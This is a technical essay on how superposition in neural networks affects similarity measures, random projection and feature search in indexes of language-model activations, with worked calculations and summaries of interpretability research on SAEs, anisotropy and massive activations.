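*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) works out how the Gram matrix affects comparisons between two networks. Researchers often compare networks using representational similarity analysis (RSA). They run both networks on the same inputs, make a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and correlate the two tables. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares tables of pairwise similarities, but in a different way. Linear regression tests how well one network's activations predict the other's.

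Liu and colleagues assume that both networks contain the same features, and that the feature strengths are uncorrelated, with mean zero and equal variance. They prove that, for a large number of inputs, the RSA score of networks A and B approaches

Tr(G_A G_B) / √(Tr(G_A²) Tr(G_B²))

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The expression is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, treated as long vectors. Linear CKA has the same limit, and the regression score also depends only on the feature directions of the two networks. The feature strengths have dropped out of all three.

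If the two networks have independent random directions and d is much smaller than m, the expected score is about d/m. Liu and colleagues write this ratio as m/n, where m is the number of neurons and n is the number of features. Two networks that each store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions score about 0.09, where 1 would mean identical geometry.

Simulations matched these formulas. Liu and colleagues generated 16,384 sparse inputs from 1,000 features, each with 2 to 64 of them active, and compressed the inputs with pairs of random matrices. All three scores fell as the compression increased, even at widths where compressed sensing theory suggests the features are still recoverable.

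They then varied the fraction of features that the two networks shared from 70% to 100%, with 1,000 features in each network. Some pairs with partial overlap and mild compression scored higher than a pair with identical features in which one network was heavily compressed. Anyone who ranked these pairs by score would therefore conclude that the networks with fewer features in common were more alike.

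Recovering the features before making the comparison removed most of the problem. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders to compress and reconstruct 1,024 known features. The two autoencoders in a pair learned different directions, so their compressed activations predicted each other poorly. But the reconstructed features of one predicted the activations of the other almost perfectly, as long as the compression was not too severe. Ordinary SAEs, trained only on the activations, came close to this result over the same range of compression.

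The last experiment used DINO and CLIP, two families of pretrained vision networks, with 630 pairs of layers and 50,000 images. For most pairs, one layer's SAE features predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because Liu and colleagues trained each pair of SAEs jointly, with an objective that rewarded reconstructing one layer's activations from the other's features. That training could give the features an advantage even if superposition had not lowered the raw scores.

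### What changes when a search stays within one network

These results compare two networks with different feature directions. An index searches the activations of a single network, so the query and the stored vectors have the same Gram matrix, and the mismatch that lowered the scores does not arise.

The theorem can still describe an index if the feature strengths themselves replace the second network, so that the second Gram matrix is the identity. For m random feature directions in d dimensions, the score is then about √(d/(d + m)). With 100,000 features in 3,584 dimensions this is 0.19, so activation similarities would correlate only weakly with feature similarities.

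This is less serious for a neighbour query than it sounds, because the score covers all pairs of tokens and most pairs have almost nothing in common. Under the theorem's assumptions, the cosine between the feature strengths of two tokens is typically about 0.003 in size. Interference between random directions adds an error of 0.017, which is much larger. But a stored token that shares half of the query's features has a cosine of about 0.5 with the query, so the same error hardly matters.

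This agrees with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that linear compression distorts global distances more than local neighbourhoods, although they leave the formal analysis to future work. It also shows that a few pairs of directions with cosines of 0.8 can change which activation a search ranks first, while random directions produce small errors that mostly cancel.

### Overlap as useful similarity

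A searcher may want related features to count as similar, but in feature space "December" is as far from "Christmas" as it is from "algebra".

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show how useful overlaps can arise. They trained small autoencoders on Wikipedia text, recording only which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk, so every word was a known feature and the words occurred together as they do in real writing. The direction for "December" overlapped with that for "Christmas", and the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. In earlier toy models of superposition, overlap was mostly a nuisance that the network had to filter out. The months formed a circle, and at 200 dimensions words with related meanings formed clusters.

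The simplest case is a linear autoencoder whose data vary along no more than d directions. The best such network can reconstruct every feature perfectly, and the interference on feature i is then exactly

(1 − ‖w_i‖²)a_i

where a_i is measured from its average and w_i is the direction for feature i, which training has made shorter than 1. A short direction recovers only part of the feature's strength, and the interference from correlated features supplies the rest.

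Networks do not always arrange their features like this. When Prieto and colleagues gave a network with a ReLU more dimensions, it placed 12 features with circular correlations in opposite pairs instead of around a circle. The clusters of words also weakened at 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a case in which features overlap because they are unrelated. If "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" almost never occur together, a model can save space by using the same dimensions for both. A neighbour query might then return a passage about algebra for one about marine life. How often each kind of overlap occurs in trained language models is an empirical question.

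### Feature distances depend on a dictionary

Liu and colleagues could measure distances in feature space because they had chosen the features themselves. For a real model, someone must first find a dictionary, which is a list of feature directions with a rule for computing their strengths. Two dictionaries that describe the same activations can give different distances.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that the choice is not arbitrary under certain conditions. Suppose a dictionary of m features describes every activation exactly, using at most s features for each, and every combination of s features occurs in sufficient variety. Then no other dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than s features each, and any dictionary with fewer than m features in total must use at least 2s of them for some activations.

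The theorem also requires the feature directions to satisfy a lower bound,

‖Fv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2s nonzero entries, where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. This bears directly on search, because v can be the difference between two tokens' feature strengths. Their activations are then at least γ times as far apart as the tokens are in feature space. In the example with the cosine of 0.8, the distance shrinks from 1.41 to 0.63, so γ can be at most 0.45. The pentagon violates the bound for any γ, since there features 1 and 3 together gave the same activation as feature 2 alone.

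Whether real models meet these conditions is uncertain. Other researchers have found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features, and that broad features in small SAEs split into narrower ones in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues argue that a limited dictionary should still recover the most common of the true features. They tested this on two large text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in every larger SAE. Between 26% and 59% of features matched across SAEs trained on different kinds of text.

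This is considerable stability, but feature distances still depend partly on which SAE computed them. A searcher who accepts this can project the feature strengths instead of the activations. By the lemma, the projection then preserves distances in feature space with the same k. But computing the strengths with an SAE of 100,000 features takes about 360 million multiplications per activation, roughly 200 times as many as a dense projection from 3,584 dimensions to 512.

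### Changing the metric before projecting

The ordinary distance between activations may itself be the wrong choice. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training gives no reason to prefer it. A language model predicts the next word from the inner products of its final activation λ with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. Replacing every γ by Aγ and every λ by A^(−T)λ, where A is any invertible matrix and A^(−T) is the transpose of its inverse, leaves all of these inner products unchanged:

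(A^(−T)λ)ᵀ(Aγ) = λᵀγ

The model makes the same predictions, but the distances between its activations change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which measurements stay the same under such changes. Nearest neighbours stay the same under rotations and uniform rescaling, but can change under general linear maps. The feature strengths computed by an SAE stay the same under any invertible linear map if the SAE's weights change to match, although the usual training loss for SAEs depends on Euclidean distance.

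Park and colleagues propose a causal inner product, which makes two concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, as English versus French and male versus female can. They estimate it from the spread of the word vectors across the vocabulary. In their experiments with LLaMA-2, it respected the relations between concepts.

An index can use a different inner product at almost no extra cost. Any inner product has the form xᵀMy, and M can be written as LᵀL, so

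xᵀMy = ⟨Lx, Ly⟩

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) computes the causal inner product by applying a linear map and then taking ordinary inner products. For activations, the map is L = A^(−T). A searcher can compute RL once and apply it to every activation. The lemma then applies to the transformed points, and ε limits the error relative to the distances between them. The causal inner product comes from the model's output vectors, so it applies to the final activation. For activations from a middle layer, the searcher would need another way to choose L.

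The evidence for this inner product is disputed. A follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and again found the predicted geometry. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the orthogonality in these studies appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Yao and colleagues report a similar argument, that directions in high-dimensional spaces already tend to be nearly orthogonal and that whitening, which rescales data to vary equally in all directions, can produce the same effect. Ordinary distance may also work better than the theory suggests. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost orthogonal in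 the usual sense.

No change of metric can remove superposition. A linear map might make the two directions with a cosine of 0.8 orthogonal, but it cannot make 100,000 directions in 3,584 dimensions all orthogonal. The root-mean-square cosine between that many directions must be at least 0.016, barely less than the 0.017 of random directions. At best, a new metric could replace large cosines between particular features with small ones between all of them, which would leave "December" no closer to "Christmas" than to "algebra".

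## Finding a single feature after projection

A researcher searching for legal text is looking for one feature, but the error of a random projection grows with the length of the whole activation, and every active feature adds to that length. An index can therefore preserve all distances well and still lose that feature.

### Fifty active features out of 16,384

Suppose a layer of width 3,584 represents m = 16,384 features, the dictionary size that Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used for a smaller Gemma 2 model in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. Suppose also that each token has s = 50 active features, all at strength 1, and that the feature directions are random and independent. Real models probably depart from both assumptions, but they make the errors easy to calculate. The index projects each activation onto a random subspace of k = 512 dimensions and rescales the result to preserve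 lengths on average.

A neighbour query compares tokens by distance. The difference between two tokens with no feature in common is a sum of 100 random unit vectors, so their squared distance is about 100. If the tokens share one feature, it cancels, and the squared distance falls by 2. But chance overlaps between the directions make squared distances vary, with a standard deviation of 100√(2/3,584) ≈ 2.4 at the full width of 3,584 dimensions. After projection to 512 dimensions, this rises to 100√(2/512) ≈ 6.3. A single shared feature is therefore hard to detect at full width, and projection makes it undetectable.

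Tokens that share many features still stand out. At full width, a stored token that shares about 5 features with the query is typically closer to it than the closest of 26 million tokens that share none. At k = 512, it has to share about 13, or a quarter of its active features. (Both figures allow for the part of the error that comes from the query's own length, which is the same for every stored token and does not affect the ranking.)

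Even with a more accurate projection, a neighbour query would not be a search for one feature, because every shared feature lowers the squared distance by 2. A token that shares the feature "this text is legal" with the query is no closer than one that shares any other feature instead.

In a direction query, the reading is 1 plus interference if the feature is active, and interference alone if it is not. Each of the 50 active features contributes an overlap of about 1/√d in size, with a random sign, so the interference has a standard deviation of √(s/d) = 0.12. The projected feature directions are random directions in k dimensions, which raises the standard deviation to

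√(s/k) = √(50/512) = 0.31

This is the same interference that a model only 512 wide would have. A Gaussian matrix gives 0.33 because it adds its own errors to the existing overlaps.

The next table shows what happens if we count a feature as active whenever its reading exceeds 0.5.

| Dimensions | Typical interference | False alarms per token | Active features missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
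| 3,584 (full width) | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.22 | 190 | 0.6 |
| 512 | 0.31 | 900 | 3 |

At k = 512, about 47 of the readings above the threshold are correct and 900 are false, so these readings can't be used to describe what a token contains.

An index, however, usually compares many tokens on one feature. In the example, each feature is active on 0.3% of tokens, or about 79,000 of the 26 million. At full width, a threshold of 0.5 finds nearly all of these tokens, along with about 300 false matches. At k = 512, the same threshold gives 1.4 million false matches.

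The top-ranked results are much more accurate than one would expect from these totals, because the highest readings mostly come from tokens where the feature is present and the interference happens to be positive. Of the first 1,000 results at k = 512, only about one would be false. Results are worse for rare features. If a feature is active on just 100 of the 26 million tokens, about three of the first ten results would be correct at k = 512. At full width, nearly all of the first 100 would be correct. A researcher who wants a few good examples of a common feature can therefore use much more compression than one who wants every example, or any example of a rare feature.

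### Strong and weak features

Suppose one of the 50 features has strength 3 and the others stay at 1. A direction query at k = 512 returns about 3 for the strong feature, so the researcher can raise the threshold to 1.5, which reduces false alarms to below 0.1 per token. Neighbour queries also improve, because sharing the strong feature lowers the squared distance between two tokens by 18, while the typical error is about 7.

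A strong feature makes the other features harder to find. By the formula for errors in inner products, the interference is typically ‖x‖/√k, so a longer activation makes every reading noisier. With 50 active features of strength 1 and k = 512, the typical interference is 0.31. If one of those features has strength 10 instead, it rises to 0.54.

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, describe this effect with the minimum-to-average ratio, which I will write as ρ in plain terms: the squared strength of the weakest active feature divided by the average squared strength of the active features. They study a simple rule that takes the s features with the largest inner products to be the active ones. For random directions and large problems without noise, the rule finds exactly the right features if

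k > (8/ρ) s ln(m − s)

With equal strengths, ρ is 1 and the example needs about 3,900 dimensions, slightly more than the model's full width. With one feature of strength 10, ρ falls to 0.34 and the number of dimensions needed roughly triples.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

These calculations assume random directions. A trained model might arrange its features better, and a searcher might read them with a better method than an inner product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) works out how much either change could help.

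They separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that x = Fa, as assumed so far. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, the inner product of x with some fixed vector recovers the feature's strength to within an error ε. Prieto and colleagues make a similar distinction for individual features, and call a feature's superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature.

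If the searcher may use any recovery method, results in compressed sensing show that a width of order s log(m/s) is enough. The method is basis pursuit, which finds the list of feature strengths with the smallest total absolute strength among those that reproduce the activation. With suitable feature directions, it exactly recovers every list with at most s active features.

Linear recovery needs far more room. Garg and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error ε and strengths between −1 and 1, the width needed to read every sparse input correctly is at most of order s² log m and at least of order

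(s²/log s) log(m/s)

The number of features can still grow exponentially with the width, but the number active at once can grow only a little faster than the square root of the width. For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery needs 20,000. These figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to one. With 100 active features and an error of 0.5, the lower bound also formally applies only when there are over 20 million features, so the comparison is only illustrative.

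The upper bound follows from limiting the overlap between directions. With s active features, the interference on any reading is at most s times the largest overlap between two directions, so it stays below ε if every overlap is below ε/s. Random directions typically overlap by 1/√d, and a union bound over all pairs shows that the largest overlap is below ε/s once d is of order (s/ε)² log m. For the example with 50 active features and an error of 0.5, this construction requires about 390,000 dimensions. Giving every feature its own orthogonal direction would take only 16,384, so the guarantee isn't useful at this size.

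The lower bound has to rule out every possible arrangement, including those that read a feature with a vector other than its own direction. Let b_i be the vector that reads feature i, and consider the table of all inner products ⟨b_i, f_j⟩. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank is at most d. The proof then has three steps:

- If d is too small, every group of m/(4s + 1) features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/s. This follows from the rank argument behind Alon's lower bound for the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.
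- Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, implies that so many pairs interfere in total that at least one b_i responds by more than ε/s to 2s other features.
- At least s of those responses have the same sign. An input that contains exactly those s features produces a false reading larger than ε.

The bound still holds after adding an offset and a ReLU to the reading, because if ReLU(⟨w, x⟩ + b) separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, then so does ⟨w, x⟩ with a suitable threshold. A ReLU can still reduce the average error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features that share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder with a ReLU recovers almost all the variance of both, but every linear decoder leaves at least half of it unexplained.

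### Which direction to search with

Garg and colleagues call f_i a feature's representation vector and b_i its probe vector. The two can differ because accurate reading requires b_i, but not f_i, to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of other features.

If the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" have a cosine of 0.8, reading "cat" with its own representation vector adds 0.8 to the result whenever "happy" is present. A probe vector orthogonal to "happy" removes this interference. In the most extreme construction by Garg and colleagues, all representation vectors point in nearly the same direction, and each is nearly orthogonal to its own probe vector, yet the probes read every feature accurately. This requires long vectors, because if all representation and probe vectors have length one and the error is small, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide.

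An SAE's encoder weights act as probes, and its decoder weights are representation vectors. The encoder weights are the natural choice for a direction query because they are trained to read features, but they can be more sensitive to projection. In the example, a probe that reads "cat" as 1 and ignores "happy" has length 1.67. Projection error is proportional to the probe's length, so it is 1.67 times as large as for the representation vector. In general, if a feature's probe and representation vector have a cosine of c, the factor is 1/c. A probe that avoids interference at full width can therefore lose part of that advantage at k = 512.

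When the feature directions are spread evenly through the space, searching with a separate probe vector works no better than searching with the feature's own direction. Shi and colleagues show that in this case the best linear probes reduce the average squared error by a factor of m/d, which is 4.6 at full width in the example. But each of these probes is the feature's own direction, shortened, so it reduces the error by shrinking all the readings and doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

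### Typical inputs

The lower bound by Garg and colleagues depends on an input whose s active features all interfere in the same direction. The proof shows that such an input exists, but not that a model would ever meet it. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks instead how wide a layer must be to read a typical input. For s active features chosen in advance and random feature directions, all m readings are within ε of the true strengths with probability at least 1 − δ if

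d ≥ (2s/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The required number of dimensions grows with s rather than s² because interference terms with random signs mostly cancel. Their sum is about √s/√d, compared with s/√d in the worst case. For the example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 6,000 dimensions instead of 390,000.

Vompa checked the theory with simulations, running 40,000 trials for each combination of 2 to 24 active features, 512 to 4,096 total features and widths of 64 to 512. A Gaussian approximation closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare. The false-alarm counts in the table above use the same kind of approximation. Fletcher and colleagues had already studied a rule with the same scaling in 2008, where the number of dimensions needed is proportional to s log m.

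In the example, the typical overlap between two directions is 0.017, which puts the interference from 50 features at 0.12. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma suggests that m directions can fit into d dimensions with overlaps of up to about √(8 ln m/d), which is 0.15 in the example. Using this worst-case overlap as the typical one would put the interference at 0.15 × √50, or about 1.04, enough to hide a feature of strength 1.

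The post *Circuits in Superposition 2* keeps the two cases apart. For single features, its typical error is of order √(s/d), and it estimates the largest of n errors by multiplying the typical error by √(2 ln n). Requiring the largest of m readings to stay below 0.5 then gives a limit of

s < d/(8 ln m)

or 46 active features at full width. The confused estimate gives the same limit if it requires the interference to stay below 1. It overstates the noise on a single reading almost ninefold, but happens to be right about how many features can be active before some reading fails. The post also finds that features carry further noise when a network computes with them over several layers. In its construction, the number of small circuits a network can run grows only with the square of the width, not exponentially.

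A search index mostly handles typical cases, since it holds tokens from ordinary text rather than inputs chosen to mislead a probe. A few wrong results among thousands also do little harm. However, this setting differs from Vompa's in two ways that matter.

Vompa's theorem assumes that the active features are fixed and the directions are then drawn at random. In an index, the directions are fixed and the same combinations of features recur. If legal passages usually contain several other features whose directions all overlap with "medical", they will usually give a raised reading for "medical", and storing more passages does not average this out. A random projection adds accidental overlaps, which also persist because the index uses the same matrix for every token.

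A direction query also involves a different number of readings, because it compares one feature across N tokens. To guarantee that no token gives a false match, the formula must use N in place of m. For 26 million tokens, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, this guarantee requires about 9,000 dimensions. Even the full-width activations have fewer dimensions than that, and they give 300 false matches in the example.

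### Recovering features from the projected vector

Because of the gap between linear and non-linear recovery, a projected vector can contain much more information than an inner product extracts. Since Rx = RFa, the dictionary for projected vectors is RF. A searcher who knows F can compute RF once and then look for the short list of features that best explains Rx.

One method is the lasso, which accepts some error in reproducing the vector in exchange for a smaller total absolute strength. Wainwright proved in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity* that, in large problems with suitable Gaussian measurements, the lasso finds the right features if the number of measurements is above a threshold and fails if it is below. Fletcher and colleagues compare this threshold with those of other methods. The next table applies their formulas to the example.

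| Method | Approximate requirement | Dimensions for 50 of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest inner products | 8s ln(m − s) | 3,900 |
| Lasso, little noise | 2s ln(m − s) + s + 1 | 1,020 |
| Basis pursuit, no noise | 2s ln(m/s) | 580 |

The formulas are approximations for large problems. Solving for the basis pursuit threshold at this exact size gives about 390 dimensions, so 512 would be enough. Basis pursuit could in principle recover all 50 active features without error from the same projected vector that produces 900 false alarms with inner products. *Universality laws for randomized dimension reduction, with applications* (2015) proves that the threshold for this kind of recovery is the same for a large class of random matrices, not just Gaussian ones.

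At high signal-to-noise ratios, the lasso's threshold also does not depend on the minimum-to-average ratio. Fletcher and colleagues consider the lasso's main advantage over simple inner products to be its ability to detect weak features among strong ones.

Solving these problems takes a lot of computation. The methods improve the list of strengths step by step, and each step multiplies by the 512 × 16,384 matrix RF and by its transpose, which takes up to 17 million multiplications. Fifty steps, the number Vompa used for one such method in a synthetic test, take up to 840 million multiplications per stored activation, compared with 512 for scoring an activation with an inner product. Applying the method to all 26 million activations would take as much computation as about 230,000 exact searches at full width.

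A searcher could instead apply non-linear recovery to the 1,000 best results of an ordinary direction query, which takes about as much computation as nine exact searches. But if the original activations are still on disk, computing 1,000 inner products at full width takes 3.6 million multiplications and reduces the interference to 0.12. Computing SAE features to store instead would take 59 million multiplications per activation with a dictionary of this size. Non-linear recovery is therefore mainly useful when only the projected vectors were kept.

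It also requires an accurate dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with up to 10,000 features, without any further projection. Iterative recovery was almost perfect at every size when they supplied the true feature directions, but when the method had to learn the directions from data, the correlation between recovered and true strengths fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. SAEs also learned substantially wrong directions, and replacing their encoders with iterative recovery did not meaningfully improve the results.

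On real activations, the benefit was small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues classified texts from eight datasets using activations from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Classifiers using iteratively recovered features averaged 95.8% accuracy, against 95.6% for linear probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for SAE features. Linear probes on full-width activations evidently lose little on such tasks, although broad categories such as the topic of a news article may be much easier to read than a single narrow feature.

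The choice of iterative method also matters. Vompa replaced activations in the language model Qwen3-4B with reconstructions from several SAEs and measured how much this raised the model's loss in predicting text. A standard SAE raised the loss by 0.100. Matching pursuit, which finds the strongest feature, subtracts it and repeats, raised it by 0.041. A method that updated all strengths together for 16 steps raised it by 0.132. Vompa attributes matching pursuit's success to the distribution of feature strengths, which in this model included a few extreme values. Subtracting the strongest features first keeps them from obscuring the weak ones, whereas a single inner product on a projected activation leaves all of their interference in place.

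## What measurements of trained models show about activation geometry

The calculations so far assumed that feature directions are random and most feature strengths are equal, and often that activations are centred on zero. None of these assumptions holds in trained language models. A dense random projection still preserves the distances between their activations, but the differences from these assumptions affect what those distances reflect and how large the errors are in a direction query.

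### A direction that all activations share

Two activations from unrelated texts often point in almost the same direction. Kawin Ethayarajh reported this in 2019 for GPT-2 and other early models. Researchers call this anisotropy, meaning that activations occupy a narrow cone instead of spreading in every direction.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured anisotropy in 21 models from five families, using the same 1,012 sentences in each of ten languages. The table shows six of these models, each at the layer where its languages overlap most. The second column is the average cosine between random pairs of activations. The third is the number of principal components (the fitted directions along which activations vary most) needed to account for 98% of the variance.

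| Model | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

Random directions would have an average cosine of zero. Daniel Biś and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the departure from zero comes from an offset common to all activations. Such an offset does not affect the distance between two activations x and y, because it cancels in the difference x − y, both before and after a linear projection.

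Random projection estimates inner products less accurately when activations share a large component. Suppose activations have length one and an average cosine of 0.99. The shared component makes up 99% of their squared length, and the part specific to each token has length 0.1. Ranking stored activations by their inner product with a given activation gives an unrelated token a score of about 0.99 and an identical one a score of 1, a gap of 0.01. Projection to k = 512 dimensions adds an error of about 0.1/√512 = 0.0044, which varies from token to token and is almost half of that gap. Centring, which subtracts the average activation from every vector before comparing them, cuts this error to a tenth. Ranking by distance gives similar accuracy without centring.

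The offset does less harm when the query is a fixed feature direction. The offset's projection error is then the same for every token, so it shifts all the readings by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking.

Centring seems to matter little for single tokens at full width. Holmström and colleagues scored how often a token's five nearest neighbours by cosine come from other languages, and centring changed each model's peak score by at most 0.010. This is only indirect evidence about search results, because individual neighbours could change while the overall score stays the same. When they averaged the activations over each sentence first, centring changed the score by up to 0.127. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes the tokens but keeps the offset that centring removes, so centring matters more for an index of whole passages.

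### Massive activations

Some activations contain a few coordinates with enormous values. William Timkey and Marten van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions" in GPT-2 in 2021. Mingjie Sun and colleagues reported "massive activations" in larger models in 2024. These extreme values appear on only a few tokens, often the first in a text.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, traced unusually large activations, which can be hundreds or thousands of times the size of other tokens' activations, to a single layer in each model they studied. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's activation has an ordinary size until the MLP in layer 7 amplifies it. The amplified activation persists in the residual stream through later layers and points in nearly the same direction regardless of the text.

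Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* and report that a single coordinate of the MLP's input controls whether this happens. The coordinate's position is fixed for each model. When its value is extreme enough, the MLP's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of the MLP's output matrix, and those columns already have the spiky shape.

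Changing the architecture may not remove the spikes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer, which should have made the spikes unnecessary. The spikes formed inside that channel anyway, and training the channel to be sparse made them stronger.

Massive activations on a few tokens do not alter the distances between ordinary tokens. A dense Gaussian projection also treats every coordinate alike, although sparse projections can fail badly on vectors dominated by a few coordinates. Massive activations are mainly a problem for direction queries. Suppose a first token's activation is 1,000 times as long as an ordinary one. Even if the search direction is exactly orthogonal to that activation, projecting to 512 dimensions produces a false reading of about 1,000/√512, or 44, times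 the length of an ordinary activation.

An ordinary token's true reading cannot exceed the length of its activation vector. The massive activations all point the same way, so they receive the same error and rank together at either the top or the bottom, depending on the random matrix. Leaving tokens with massive activations out of the index avoids this.

### How variance is spread across directions

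In the table above, two principal components account for 98% of the variance in three of the six models. Holmström and colleagues found the same in every Qwen3 model and in every BLOOM model with at least a billion parameters, whether the width was 1,024 or 5,120.

Massive activations could produce this pattern almost by themselves. If each of the 3,900 documents in the Gemma 2 collection had one massive activation, on its first token, those tokens would make up 0.015% of the collection. If these activations were 100 times the ordinary length, they would account for about 60% of the collection's variance. At 1,000 times, they would account for over 99%.

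When variance falls off this fast, a projection fitted to the data looks far better than a random one. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the k directions with the most variance, so no other projection onto k directions loses less squared distance on average. In Qwen3-8B, two principal components would preserve 98% of the average squared distance, while a random projection to 512 dimensions has a typical error of 6%.

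Those two numbers can still be useless for a search. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify a token's language from different parts of its activation. In the middle layers of the models with two dominant components, classifiers given only those components did no better than chance (10%), while classifiers given only the remaining 2% of the variance were right 96–99% of the time. A fitted projection to 512 dimensions would keep 510 more components and might well preserve the language information, but the result is a reason not to choose k by the share of variance it retains.

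A random projection doesn't discard the language in this way, but its error can hide it. If the two dominant components make up 98% of a squared distance, the remaining 2% is only a third of the typical error at k = 512. The error scales with the distance between the two tokens, so it is smaller when they agree along the dominant directions. Removing those directions before projecting gives all pairs this smaller error.

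At the other extreme, OPT-6.7B needs 3,477 of its 4,096 directions to capture 98% of the variance, so PCA can reduce the dimension much less. If the variance is spread fairly evenly over those directions, the activations also resemble the Gaussian cloud discussed earlier, in which projection often reversed the order of candidate neighbours. But real activations form clusters, which should make the nearest neighbours stand out more than in such a cloud.

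Other measurements fall between these extremes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that what each layer of a Llama model adds to the residual stream clusters in about 500–800 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. The cosines between the additions of adjacent layers, taken on different tokens, had a standard deviation of 0.033. Random directions in a space of about 940 dimensions would have the same spread. These figures describe each layer's additions separately, and the sum across layers can fill much more of the space if different layers use different directions.

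The dominant directions may not be part of a sparse sum of features. In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues propose that activations also contain a dense part that occupies a few dimensions and matters for the model's computation. They test this by training SAEs alongside a small linear channel meant to absorb the dense part. The stronger guarantee for sparse sums would not directly cover activations with such a part.

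### How much feature directions overlap

Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate their directions, as Shi and colleagues point out. Overlaps between SAE directions and distances between features therefore depend partly on the SAE, and observation alone cannot separate the SAE's influence from the model's own arrangement of features.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided this problem by treating vocabulary tokens as the features. A language model's output matrix contains one vector per token, so the feature vectors don't need to be estimated. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No token vector had zero length, so each model fits more than 50,000 directions into at most several thousand dimensions.

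The mean squared cosine between these output-token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, as it does for random directions, though the data were too noisy for Liu, Liu and Gore to fit a line. This rough match supports using random directions to estimate typical interference, if the features inside a model behave like its output tokens.

Large overlaps between feature directions can change which neighbour comes first while barely affecting the average overlap. If each of 50,000 random directions in 3,584 dimensions also had two others at a cosine of 0.8 to it, the mean squared cosine would rise by only 9%, which would be hard to notice in noisy data. In the earlier example, overlaps of 0.8 were enough to make the query's nearest neighbour a token that shared no feature with it.

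Overlap may also depend on how common a feature is. Liu, Liu and Gore trained small networks in which some features occurred more often than others. The frequent features had overlaps close to the theoretical minimum, and the rare ones had larger overlaps. At width d, about d²/2 features could have overlaps this low at once, or 6.4 million at a width of 3,584. A search for a rare feature already has few tokens to find, and if language models do the same, each reading would also contain more interference.

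Features that occur together can usefully share directions, as in the "December" and "Christmas" example from Prieto and colleagues. The strongest example in their networks involved words about the Beatles. The network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input. It did much better in real passages because related words, such as the band members' surnames, added to the reading for "Beatles". This context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word.

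When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the network's ReLU and negative offset removed the false signal. A direction query lacks this filter, so passages about the band that never name it would score highly. A random projection would approximately preserve those scores. Whether these matches are errors depends on whether the researcher is searching for the word or the topic.

These networks are much simpler than a language model. They also encoded frequent and rare features differently. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder.

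### Features that form circles

Some features span more than one direction. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, each of which spans two dimensions.

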